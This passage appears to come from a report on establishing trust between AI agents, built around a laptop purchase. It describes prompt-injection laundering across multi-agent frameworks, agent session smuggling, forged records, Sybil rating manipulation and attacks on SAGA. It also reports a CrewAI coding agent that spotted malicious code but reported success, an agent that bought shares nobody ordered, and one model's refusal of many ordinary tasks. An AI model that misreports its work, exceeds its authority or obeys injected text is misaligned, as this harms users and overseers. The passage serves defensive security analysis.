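A firm can narrow the permissions of its own agents, but not those of a supplier's agent. Suppose the research agent finds a fifth laptop seller on the open web, whose agent offers 50 machines at $900 each. Before the negotiation agent replies, the firm has to decide what evidence about this unfamiliar agent to accept and how much to risk on it.

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) sorts the possible grounds for trust into six kinds: claim, brief, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Hu and Rong based their ratings of each kind on argument and a comparison of published designs, and ran no experiments. The last column of the table applies Reid and colleagues' governance tiers, which Hu and Rong don't use.

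| Ground for trust | What it can establish | How a dishonest party games it | Tier it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description (claim) | What the operator says the agent can do | Overstates its abilities, or plants instructions in the description | Singular; elsewhere only for finding candidates |
| Certified identity (brief) | Who runs the agent, or a property that an issuer checked | Deceives the issuer, or keeps using a credential after the facts change | Federated, where members accept the same issuers |
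| Cryptographic proof (proof) | That certain code ran, or that a certain party signed | Proves only the favourable steps | Open, for digital work that software can check |
| Money at stake (stake) | That the operator loses money if someone catches it cheating | Waits for a deal worth more than the deposit | Federated or open, if someone can judge disputes |
| Ratings (reputation) | What earlier customers reported | Invents customers, or returns under a new name | Federated, where joining has a real cost |
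| Limits on action (constraint) | The most harm the other agent can do | Works through the channels the firm leaves open | All three |

### Agent cards

Under the Agent2Agent protocol, each agent publishes an agent card that lists its identity, skills and contact details. The card is typically a structured text file at a standard web address. The fifth seller's card might offer bulk laptop sales with delivery in ten days. The research agent can read the card without any prior arrangement, and the seller can update it whenever its stock changes, which no outside certifier could keep up with.

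A card is not evidence that its contents are true, even if the seller signs it and an encrypted connection protects it on the way. Some inaccurate cards will come from honest operators because, as Hu and Rong point out, a language model may overstate its own competence. The card is also text written by a stranger, so an attacker could put instructions for the research agent in it.

As of November 2025, Agent2Agent combined these cards with the login and network controls that businesses already use. Each business decided which agents to admit, and the protocol had no common system of ratings, deposits or proofs of correct work. Hu and Rong consider this practical where an organisation already knows the participants, because it can keep a list of approved agents and tie each card to a known domain, but the fifth seller is not on any such list.

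### Certified identity

A credential is a statement that an issuer has signed, such as a marketplace's confirmation that a company has registered with it. Website certificates are a familiar example. The negotiation agent can check the signature with the issuer's public key, and a seller's language model cannot forge a signature by writing persuasive text.

The firm still depends on the issuer, which may be negligent or slow to cancel a credential after the holder starts to misbehave. A credential may also be accurate but irrelevant, as when a seller presents a data security certificate as a sign of reliable delivery. Similarly, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the certificates behind secure websites authenticate domains, not conduct.

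*AGTP-TRUST* (2026) shows how little a verified identity may require. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body that has not adopted it. An agent reaches the draft's highest trust level if its operator proves control of a web domain, enters the agent's founding record in a public log, or uses a hybrid method. The agent then becomes eligible for financial transactions and for work across several organisations. The domain check would help the firm trace a laptop seller's agent, but it wouldn't predict whether the laptops will arrive, because a fraudulent seller can control a domain as easily as an honest one.

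*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity link its name to its operator, service address, model or software version, authority over money, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. The version matters because a supplier can replace its agent's model during negotiations while the company's certificate remains valid. Hu and Rong would put an agent on probation after a major update, a change of owner or a security incident.

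### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google, PayPal and other companies introduced in 2025, uses credentials to record a buyer's consent. The main one is the mandate, which states what the buyer authorised and in what circumstances. According to Hu and Rong, it can include a spending cap, a summary of the cart and whether a person was present. The relevant parties sign the mandate, and the agent presents it with each transaction. An intermediary with narrow permissions, rather than the agent, handles sensitive payment details.

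In the laptop purchase, a mandate might record that the manager authorised up to $50,000 for 50 laptops and was not present at checkout. Like a signed delegation token, the mandate mainly protects the other side, here the seller and the payment company, which can produce it in a dispute. It gives the firm little information about the seller, and it would still be valid if the purchasing agent ordered laptops with too little memory.

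In November 2025, the protocol still relied on lists of approved participants, which give some assurance about who is taking part but slow the entry of newcomers. It had no standard format for ratings or deposits. Hu and Rong expected payment companies to fill part of that gap with their own records of disputed charges.

### Proof of what an agent ran

Cryptographic proof lets a firm check some things without relying on the seller's honesty or history. A digital signature shows who sent a quote. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, can sign a statement identifying the code it ran. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed a stated rule without revealing its input data.

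Suppose the fifth seller promises every customer the same discount formula. A zero-knowledge proof could show that its agent applied the formula to its confidential costs, but not that the formula was fair or that the warehouse will ship new machines. In Hu and Rong's terms, proofs guarantee integrity but not alignment, because an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy. Somebody also has to specify in advance what needs proof. A seller that makes this choice itself can prove the favourable steps and omit the rest.

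Proofs take time and money to produce, sealed hardware can leak data, and an attacker can overload a verifier with checks that take a lot of computation. Hu and Rong therefore recommend using proofs and sealed hardware for a few high-impact steps, such as signing an output or attesting to the use of a privileged tool.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard proposed in 2025, provides a way to find and assess unfamiliar agents through records on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It addresses a gap in Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol, neither of which inherently covers discovery and trust. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent identifier linked to a file describing it, its Reputation Registry collects ratings, and its Validation Registry records independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the work with its own money at stake,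 verify a zero-knowledge proof of a model's computation, or rely on a trusted execution environment.

ERC-8004 has been live on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026, but Xiong and colleagues found no deployment of its Validation Registry on any of the three blockchains they studied up to 13 May. An agent that consulted the system in that period could see identities and ratings, but not the stronger evidence that the Validation Registry is meant to provide.

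### How large a stake has to be

A stake is a deposit that an agent's operator loses if someone proves that the agent cheated. The stake gives an unfamiliar operator a reason to behave well even if that operator never expects to deal with the firm again.

Suppose the fifth seller could save $40 per laptop by fitting cheaper memory than it promised, a gain of $2,000 on the order. The firm tests a few machines on arrival and would catch the substitution a quarter of the time. If G is the gain from cheating, p the chance of detection and S the stake, then

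expected profit from cheating = G − pS

Cheating stops being profitable only when S exceeds G/p, which is $2,000 ÷ 0.25 = $8,000. With a deposit of $2,000, equal to the gain, the seller would still expect to make $1,500 by cheating.

This assumes that the seller keeps the $2,000 even when the firm catches it. If the firm gets the money back, the seller gains only in the three-quarters of cases that go undetected, and the threshold falls to $6,000. Better inspection also reduces the stake required. If the seller keeps the money, a stake above $4,000 is enough when the chance of detection is 50%, but at 10% the stake must exceed $20,000 on an order worth $45,000.

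Mistaken verdicts raise the stake needed to deter cheating. If an honest seller has a chance q of losing its stake through an error, the stake has to exceed G/(p − q). With q at 2%, that is about $8,700, and an honest seller would expect to lose about $174 per order to such errors. If the judge were as likely to convict an honest seller as a dishonest one, no stake would deter cheating.

A seller can also use one deposit to back several deals. Suppose it stakes $8,500, enough for one order, and then gains $10,000 by cheating on five similar orders at once. If each buyer independently has a one-in-four chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 76%, so the seller's expected loss is only about $6,500. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to reserve a separate stake for each open order, much as a firm has to reserve money that several of its own agents might spend.

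Hu and Rong describe other ways a stake can fail. A seller may behave well on small orders and cheat on a large one, when the gain exceeds anything it can lose. It may also collude with whoever judges the dispute. A purely malicious attacker may accept the loss to do damage. If an agent is hijacked, its operator forfeits the stake while the hijacker keeps the gain. A large stake also excludes honest sellers who cannot afford it. Hu and Rong would start with a small stake for low-impact tasks and raise it with the potential harm. They would define the grounds for forfeiture in advance, using evidence that others can verify, and allow appeals.

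These calculations depend on p, which is hard to estimate because undetected cheating leaves no record. The firm could measure p by planting known faults in a delivery and counting how often its inspectors find them.

### False identities and rigged ratings

Reputation can indicate qualities that are hard to prove, such as whether a seller answers questions promptly or packs its goods well. It depends on customers reporting honestly and on an agent keeping the same identity long enough for its record to matter. Hu and Rong cite a 2001 paper by Friedman and Resnick, *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, to support the claim that even an ideal reputation system fails without plentiful honest feedback and identities that are hard to fake.

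A seller that can easily create a new identity can leave a bad record behind. Suppose a good record is worth an extra $300 per order and takes five orders to rebuild. Abandoning it costs the seller $1,500, so a single fraud worth $2,000 leaves the seller $500 better off under a new name. The firm could treat every newcomer as a possible fraudster, but honest newcomers would then struggle to get their first orders.

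They also allow a seller to rate itself through a Sybil attack, in which one party operates many identities that appear independent. Several real sellers can get much the same result by agreeing to praise each other. Xiong and colleagues measured how easy self-rating is in ERC-8004. Its Reputation Registry forbids an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating the agent, but anyone else can rate it without having dealt with it. An owner can therefore create a second wallet, put a little money in it and use it to leave a good review.

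A simple average is especially vulnerable because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, one false rating of

v = (n + 1)t − nm

moves the mean to any target t. Take a seller with 20 honest ratings that average 60 out of 100. A single rating of 690 raises its mean to 90. The same formula works in reverse. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

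Capping ratings or using the median instead of the mean would not help much when every new reviewer is almost free. If the registry capped ratings at 100, the seller would need 60 perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost about 16 cents at the median fee on Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains. Using the median would stop one extreme rating from dominating, but 21 false ratings would outnumber the 20 honest ones and cost about six cents.

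| Measure, to 13 May 2026 | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no rating after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
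| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by finding wallets whose first money came, directly or through other wallets, from the same source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since one company may fund wallets for many unrelated customers. The ratings support their interpretation, because reviewers in the largest groups moved through long lists of agents, repeatedly using the same scores and labels. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

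The ratings would be hard to use even if every reviewer were honest. The registry lets each reviewer choose what to measure and on what scale, so an agent's average may combine a satisfaction score with its revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, some ratings labelled "review" use a five-point scale and others use a 100-point one.

So far, the sums are small. Among Base agents whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents. That is still 259 times the median cost of manipulating a score, but it is weak evidence of how people would behave if thousands of dollars depended on a rating. The study did not establish that anyone had lost money because of a false rating. Many of the inactive registrations may also be innocent, because some platforms register identities in bulk and distribute them to users. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a separate study by Mafrur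 and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little use.

Xiong and colleagues propose several changes to the standard, none of which they built or tested. Each label would have a fixed unit and range, and the registry would limit how much one reviewer can affect a score. A rating would have to refer to a real payment or task. Wallets funded from the same source would count as one reviewer, and influencing a score would cost more when more value depends on it.

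Requiring a payment would help less than it seems, because a seller can buy from itself with a second wallet and lose only the transaction fee. Grouping wallets by their source of money would catch a careless seller but might miss one that funds each wallet from a different source. The most reliable fix is to count each person or company only once, but that requires somebody to verify identities, which an open registry is designed to avoid.

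### SAGA

A marketplace that controls admission can verify identities. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025; published at the computer security conference NDSS in 2026) presents a system of this kind, including a working implementation. A central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and agents, and each user decides which outside agents may contact their own. If the marketplace ran the Provider, a supplier's agent would reach the firm's negotiation agent as follows.

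1. The manager and someone at the supplier open accounts. An outside identity service confirms that each is a real person.
2. The manager registers the negotiation agent with its network address, its public keys, a batch of one-time keys and a contact policy. The policy might allow ten one-time keys to any sales agent at the supplier's domain. If several rules match an agent, the most specific one applies. The Provider checks the manager's signatures and signs the agent's record.
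3. The supplier's agent asks the Provider for access. If the policy permits it, the Provider sends the negotiation agent's address and a single one-time key, then deducts one from the supplier's allowance.
4. The two agents check each other's certificates and derive a shared secret by a method called Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each combines its own private number, x or y, with the public number the other has made from its private one. Because (g<sup>x</sup>)<sup>y</sup> = (g<sup>y</sup>)<sup>x</sup>, both get the same result without ever sending it. The negotiation agent uses the secret to encrypt an access token containing an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the supplier agent's public key.
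5. The supplier's agent attaches the token to every message. The negotiation agent refuses a token that has expired, reached its limit or belongs to another agent. The supplier's agent must then return to the Provider for another key.

With ten keys and a limit of ten messages per token, the supplier's agent could send at most 100 messages before the firm had to renew the agent's allowance. The firm could also block the agent sooner by changing the policy, but a token already in use would remain valid until it expired or reached its limit.

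The delay depends mainly on how often agents return to the Provider. For m messages and a limit of Q messages per token, it is

(round trip to the Provider + cryptographic work) × ⌈m/Q⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Syros and colleagues measured the cryptographic work at 7 milliseconds. If a round trip takes 150 milliseconds, 100 messages incur about 1.6 seconds of delay with ten messages per token, and 15.7 seconds with a new token for every message. A higher limit saves time but lets a hijacked agent send more messages before anyone checks its access again.

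Syros and colleagues also tested SAGA on three tasks: scheduling a meeting, preparing an expense report and writing a blog post. They assumed that the agents were in Asia and Europe and the Provider was on the US west coast. Under those conditions, the protocol added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes, which is less than 0.6% of the time for each task. The language models took up nearly all the remaining time. The Provider also needs about 0.2 seconds to register each user or agent, but only once. In their conference presentation, the researchers reported that SAGA could handle about 270 million agents with the register divided among seven groups of servers.

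In its developers' tests, SAGA rejected seven of eight attacks, including a stolen token, an impersonated agent and an agent trying to register copies of itself. In the eighth, the attacker held a valid token, so the system accepted its messages until the token ran out. The conference version also includes proofs, made with two formal verification tools, that the protocol authenticates agents and keeps their communication secret.

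These results depend on the strong assumption that attackers can't defeat the identity service, so SAGA's resistance to false identities is only as good as that service. The presentation also lists defence against prompt injection as a non-goal. A supplier's agent with a valid token can still send the negotiation agent a planted instruction, and SAGA only limits how many times it can try.

SAGA also assumes an honest Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), co-written by two members of the SAGA team, shows that an attacker who controls parts of the Provider could admit users without checking their identity, hand out extra keys, copy private data or discard a request to shut down an agent.

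Their strongest remedy has several servers agree on each operation, so that a few compromised ones cannot change the outcome. For the most common requests, its throughput was only about 1% of the original system's. Monitoring the Provider's logs for suspicious behaviour preserved about 95% of the original speed, and having users' agents send test requests preserved about 85%. These faster methods detect misconduct only after it starts. A marketplace could combine the approaches and reserve the slow method for its most sensitive agents.

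*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes SAGA as strong within one administrative domain but argues that it requires a trusted party, which a wider network may not have. The four suppliers could accept the marketplace as Provider. The fifth seller hasn't joined, so the firm would have to persuade it to register or deal with it without SAGA's protections.

### Limits that hold whatever the other agent does

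The firm can limit its exposure without the fifth seller's cooperation. It can let the seller's agent send messages but not open files. It can also run that agent's attachments in an isolated environment and cap the number of requests the agent makes. Narrowing the permissions of the firm's own agents limits the damage further.

Limits work whether the other agent is malicious, mistaken or hijacked. Certificates and good ratings are weaker against hijacking because they may remain after an attacker takes over an honest supplier's agent. But an agent can still do harm through the channel that the limits permit, and a firm that restricts its own agents too tightly may leave them unable to trade. Hu and Rong also warn that a firm may assume its restrictions are perfect and stop monitoring.

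They recommend requiring more evidence as the possible harm grows. The research agent could read the fifth seller's product page with only an agent card as evidence, provided it has read-only access. They would require a signed authorisation, a secure receipt and a modest refundable bond for a small, reversible payment. An order worth $45,000 would need proof or several independent validators, a stake or insurance matched to the worst possible loss, and a person to review exceptions. They reserve mandatory human approval and backup systems for critical uses such as medicine. Ratings could help rank the candidates at any level, but a highly rated seller should still have to pass the other checks. As with permissions, software outside the model should enforce these levels.

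The advice for large transactions suits digital work better than laptop purchases, because no proof about the seller's software can show what is in the boxes. A sensible alternative would be to order one laptop, confirm which legal entity is selling it, and then buy the other 49 with payment due after delivery. A seller that never ships the rest would then receive only the price of the first laptop. Paying after delivery would not reveal cheaper memory in the delivered laptops, so the firm would still need a large enough stake or a more thorough inspection.

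## Checking messages and work received from other agents

Once the firm has agreed to deal with a supplier, its agents receive and act on the supplier's quotes, attachments and answers. A quote can do harm by containing a prompt injection, such as an instruction to send the deposit to a new bank account, or by giving false information, such as listing 16 gigabytes of memory for a laptop that has eight. A quote doesn't need to contain instructions, so software can try to keep any that appear away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. But a false memory size looks just like a true one, so an agent can detect it only by checking it against other information.

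### How an injected instruction passes between agents

A prompt injection can reach an agent that never reads outside text. In the earlier example, the negotiation agent copies a supplier's sentence into its summary for the payment agent. Each handoff that omits the source makes the sentence look more like a legitimate request.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) likens this to laundering and measures how often it works. The researchers asked three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, mostly in their default configurations, to open a web page or file that contained an attack. The planted text resembled an ordinary error report. The sub-agent that read it passed the "error" to the orchestrator, which tried to fix it by having another agent run the attacker's program. The attack exploited the orchestrator's tendency to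 respond to failures by trying something else, which is partly why orchestrators are useful.

The team ran every variant ten times. In the main test, a web page directed the agents to a harmful file, and the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. In one AutoGen configuration, it succeeded every time with GPT-4o-mini. The averages are approximate, because the paper reports 58% for that configuration, but the rates for its four models average 76.5%. Older injection templates, designed for single agents, succeeded in at most 1% of runs. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but the laundered version succeeded in 58% to 90% of runs with that model.

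In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside the code, but did not pass them on to the orchestrator. It reported success instead, and the orchestrator then ordered the program to run.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that refuses a command from a user or a retrieved document will accept it from another agent. Each of 18 models received the same malicious command by all three routes. Seventeen ran it at least once when a user typed it, and 15 did when it was in a document they retrieved. All 18 ran it when another agent asked for it, including three that had resisted at least one of the other routes.

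Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded, so the figure of 18 out of 18 doesn't mean that every attempt worked. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out whatever the other agent sent, and its instructions contained almost no security guidance. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the receiving agent carries out requests without checking them, which is a common design but not the only one.

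A follow-up with three of the models suggests that restricting the receiving agent's tools can help. When the agent had only a tool for testing network connections, none of the three models ran the attacker's command at another agent's request. Each picked out the network address the tool needed and dropped the rest. But when the tool was a file-search program with an option to run other commands, the attack succeeded on all three.

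### Results for newer models

Both studies used models that developers have since replaced. Triedman and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and the newest models in the other study date from July 2025. Later studies tested related attacks on current models but did not repeat these exact experiments.

The closest comparison is by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026). In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they divided the AgentDojo tasks among an orchestrator and two to four sub-agents. With no special defence, injections succeeded in 36.1% of 949 attacked tasks with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. The team warns that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks without an attack, which probably lowered the injection success rate for that model.

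Not every newer model resists these attacks so well. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes tests in which attackers use planted text to tamper with legal work. The attacks succeeded 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, but 66.2% against GPT-5.2 and 58.1% against GPT-5.4. Greater general ability may not be enough to protect a model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public attack competition, found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack.

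Attackers also do better when they ask for less. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared injections that demand an unrelated action with injections that stay close to the user's task and make the result wrong. On AgentDojo, the success rates were:

| Model | Unrelated action, one attempt | Wrong result, one attempt | Wrong result, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
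| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 13.1% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 32.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |

For the laptop purchase, this suggests that a supplier would have little success ordering the research agent to make a payment, but a better chance of getting it to record the wrong memory size.

### Agent session smuggling

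Unlike a fixed web page, another agent can adapt its messages to the replies it receives. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack that exploits this, which it calls agent session smuggling. The team built a financial assistant that used the Agent2Agent protocol to request market news from a research assistant that the team had made malicious.

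In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of apparently harmless clarifying questions before answering. In its replies, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its system instructions, its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In the second, the research assistant added requirements to the job, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. Both times, the research assistant eventually delivered the news summary, which is all that an ordinary chat window would have shown the user.

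Unit 42 found no flaw in Agent2Agent itself. The attack relies on agents remembering a conversation and trusting the other party, so it could work over any protocol that supports long exchanges. Unit 42 had not seen the attack used outside its own tests. It published two demonstrations and no success rate, so its report shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products meant to stop such attacks.

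Other experiments suggest that long exchanges do weaken an agent's resistance. In a small test on an Agent2Agent system, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that a single injection failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times worked in three of five. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) tested coding agents on fraudulent websites that gave correct help before attacking. Against OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded in 25.0% of 56 scenarios with no earlier help and in 85.7% after five helpful answers. A supplier's agent might similarly answer five warranty questions correctly before sending a false account number.

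Unit 42 recommends four defences but reports no tests of them. Software could pause before any sensitive action and ask the user to confirm it through a channel that no model controls, such as a phone notification. This would have stopped the share purchase even if the financial assistant had noticed nothing wrong. The client agent could also compare each message with the original request and end the session when the subject drifts. That should catch a share purchase during a request for news, but the results for on-task injections suggest that it would miss a question that fits the conversation, such as a laptop seller asking "What is your budget?" Signed agent cards would expose an impostor but not a genuine supplier whose agent has turned malicious. The fourth defence is to show users what their agent is doing, which helps only if somebody is watching.

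### Keeping data apart from instructions

A more thorough defence prevents outside text from determining an agent's actions. CaMeL, a design for single agents, does this by splitting the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and when. The other reads outside text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks the origin of every value. An injected sentence may still corrupt a summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

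Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this protection can fail when several protected agents work together. They asked an orchestrator to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents handled it safely as data, but the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that message as its user's request and also sent the applicants' details to an outside email address.

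The team also proved that any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if the agents can freely pass on tool results and at least one tool returns untrusted data.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the laptop purchase, the payment agent might receive the instruction "pay the deposit for the agreed order", with the amount and account number as separate values. If the supplier's planted sentence arrived with the account number, the planning model would never read it.

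Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Individual protection therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement on this benchmark, but every attack that got past it had crossed from one agent to another.

These protections reduce the number of tasks the agents complete. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents, individual protection lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without protection, so for that model the benchmarks show fewer completed tasks and no security benefit. The argument for still using the protection is that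 its guarantee doesn't depend on the model recognising new attacks.

Multi-CaMeL is harder to apply to bargaining. It suits a hierarchy in which one agent calls another as a tool and can plan the calls in advance, but the negotiation agent has to choose each reply based on the supplier's last message. The design also doesn't check whether a value is true, so if the account number is false, the payment agent will still send the money to that account.

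### False reports and withheld facts

Anthropic tested how well its models handle false information when nobody is giving them orders. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a situation it could not observe, such as which of several routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener received no warning that any scout might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, so an attentive listener could work out which scout to ignore.

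Newer models did better. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The Sonnet models kept relying on the lying scout even after the other scouts had contradicted it.

The company's other experiment required the opposite behaviour. In a hidden-profile task, the facts that every member knows point to the wrong answer, while the facts that point to the right one are scattered among individual members. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model, in which groups of four agents discussed two options in areas such as hiring, investment and property, then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups built on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from a single random choice for the group. A lone agent with all the facts was right nearly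 every time, so the agents could judge the evidence once they had it. The groups went wrong because agents didn't share the decisive facts or didn't change their minds after hearing them.

A general instruction to be more suspicious would help the listener and hurt the groups. Suppose the purchasing agent receives 20 reports, each contradicting everything else it has heard. Ten come from suppliers' agents, and eight of those are false. The other ten come from the firm's own agents, each of which has read a document that no other agent has seen, and eight of those are true. If the purchasing agent believes all 20, it makes ten mistakes. If it rejects all 20, it avoids the false reports but discards ten true ones, so it still makes ten mistakes. Rejecting only the suppliers' reports would reduce the number to four.

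The purchasing agent does better in the last case because it considers who sent each report. Anthropic makes the same point about courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. The company argues that agents don't have comparable institutions yet. It also argues that its models understand in the abstract that sources have motives, but don't reliably act on that understanding without prompting.

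Testing sources beforehand can give agents a basis for this judgement. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), agents first answer a few warm-up questions on their own, and the system uses the answers to set how much weight each agent gives the others. This can identify a source that is wrong from the beginning, but it protects less against one that behaves well during the warm-up, as the fraudulent websites did.

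### Structured handoffs

An agent can judge a report's source only if the handoff identifies it. A structured handoff replaces a free-form summary with fixed fields that software can check. For each laptop on the shortlist, the firm could require the price, the currency, whether the price includes tax, the exact passage from the seller's page, and any doubts the research agent had. The purchasing agent's software could reject an entry with an empty field. It could also add tax to any price quoted without it, which would have prevented the earlier mix-up that put the order over budget. A field for warnings would have given the coding agent in the CrewAI runs a place to report the malicious program, and the software could have refused to run anything with an unresolved warning.

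Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured what gets lost when an agent summarises freely. They put forged records in a store of files and asked questions about 180 fictional facts. Each forgery could be recognised because it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. Two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, searched the files either with a strong model or through a cheaper sub-agent.

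Faced with a set of five forged documents in Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 gave the attacker's answer for one of 180 facts when it read the files itself and for 75 when it delegated the reading to Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol faced a forged expert note and made no errors when it worked alone but 44 when it used a weaker sub-agent. Where the researchers tested a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator, delegation produced at most one error in either tool. The sub-agent's weakness therefore seems to matter more than delegation itself.

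The sub-agents' reports help explain the difference. When Opus 5 read the five forgeries itself, it pointed out the missing reference line every time. Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 cases. Opus 5 then gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 cases (22%), compared with 54 of the 84 (64%) where the report left it out. A required field for a record's origin might prevent some of these errors, though 22% is still far worse than one in 180. The comparison also shows only a correlation, and Wang and Mannby found no clear link like this for the forged expert note.

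The paper's title overstates the case for a strong orchestrator. The strong models caught some forgeries and missed others. GPT-5.6 Sol, reading alone, accepted a forged correction notice for 172 of the 180 facts. When the researchers removed both giveaways, it accepted all 180 and Opus 5 accepted 175. A complete and accurate handoff would have passed such a forgery along.

Wang and Mannby also compared defences, running each condition 40 times. The attack succeeded 15 times with no defence, three times when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, once with a warning that the files might be unreliable, and never when the orchestrator had to read the record itself. The difference between three and one is too small to show that the warning works better than the quotation. The comparison counted only successful forgeries, so it doesn't show whether the warning made the agents doubt genuine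 records, a drawback one would expect from the hidden-profile groups.

### How errors accumulate along a chain

A small error rate at each handoff becomes a large one over a long delegation chain. If each of n hops introduces an error with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each hop independently introduces an error with probability p = 2%, the chance of at least one error in ten hops is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. Suppose a check after each hop catches a share c of the errors, and somebody corrects every error it catches. The error rate per hop then falls to p(1 − c). If c is 80%, that rate is 0.4%, and the chance of an error surviving somewhere in the chain is 1 − 0.996<sup>10</sup>, or about 4%.

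| Checks after each hop | Share of errors caught | Error rate left per hop | Chance of an error over ten hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% | 18.3% |
| One | 80% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Two that miss different errors at random | 96% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Two that miss the same errors | 80% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| One that shares half of the worker's blind spots | 40% | 1.2% | 11.4% |

The last row assumes that half of the worker's errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares. The checker catches none of those and 80% of the rest, so it catches 40% overall. It would catch 80% of errors in any test that used random mistakes, but most of its benefit would disappear in use.

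A single check at the end of the chain, with the same 80% catch rate, would leave an error in about 3.7% of cases. That is no worse than checking every hop, but the firm may have paid before the check happens. Checks can also reject correct work. If each check rejects 5% of correct handoffs, checking all ten handoffs in a chain gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

Reid and colleagues observe that agents perform best in software engineering, where programs can test the output and errors are found quickly. In long-term planning, there is often no correct answer to compare a plan with, and an early error affects every later step. The independence assumption is also unrealistic here, because an agent that starts from a wrong figure may reason correctly and still be wrong at every hop.

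### Why checkers repeat a worker's mistakes

A checker that uses the same model as the worker is likely to share some of the worker's habits. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one model at the same time, 18 of them independently gave their branch of a software project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, more than half of the agents chose to build one of two types of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

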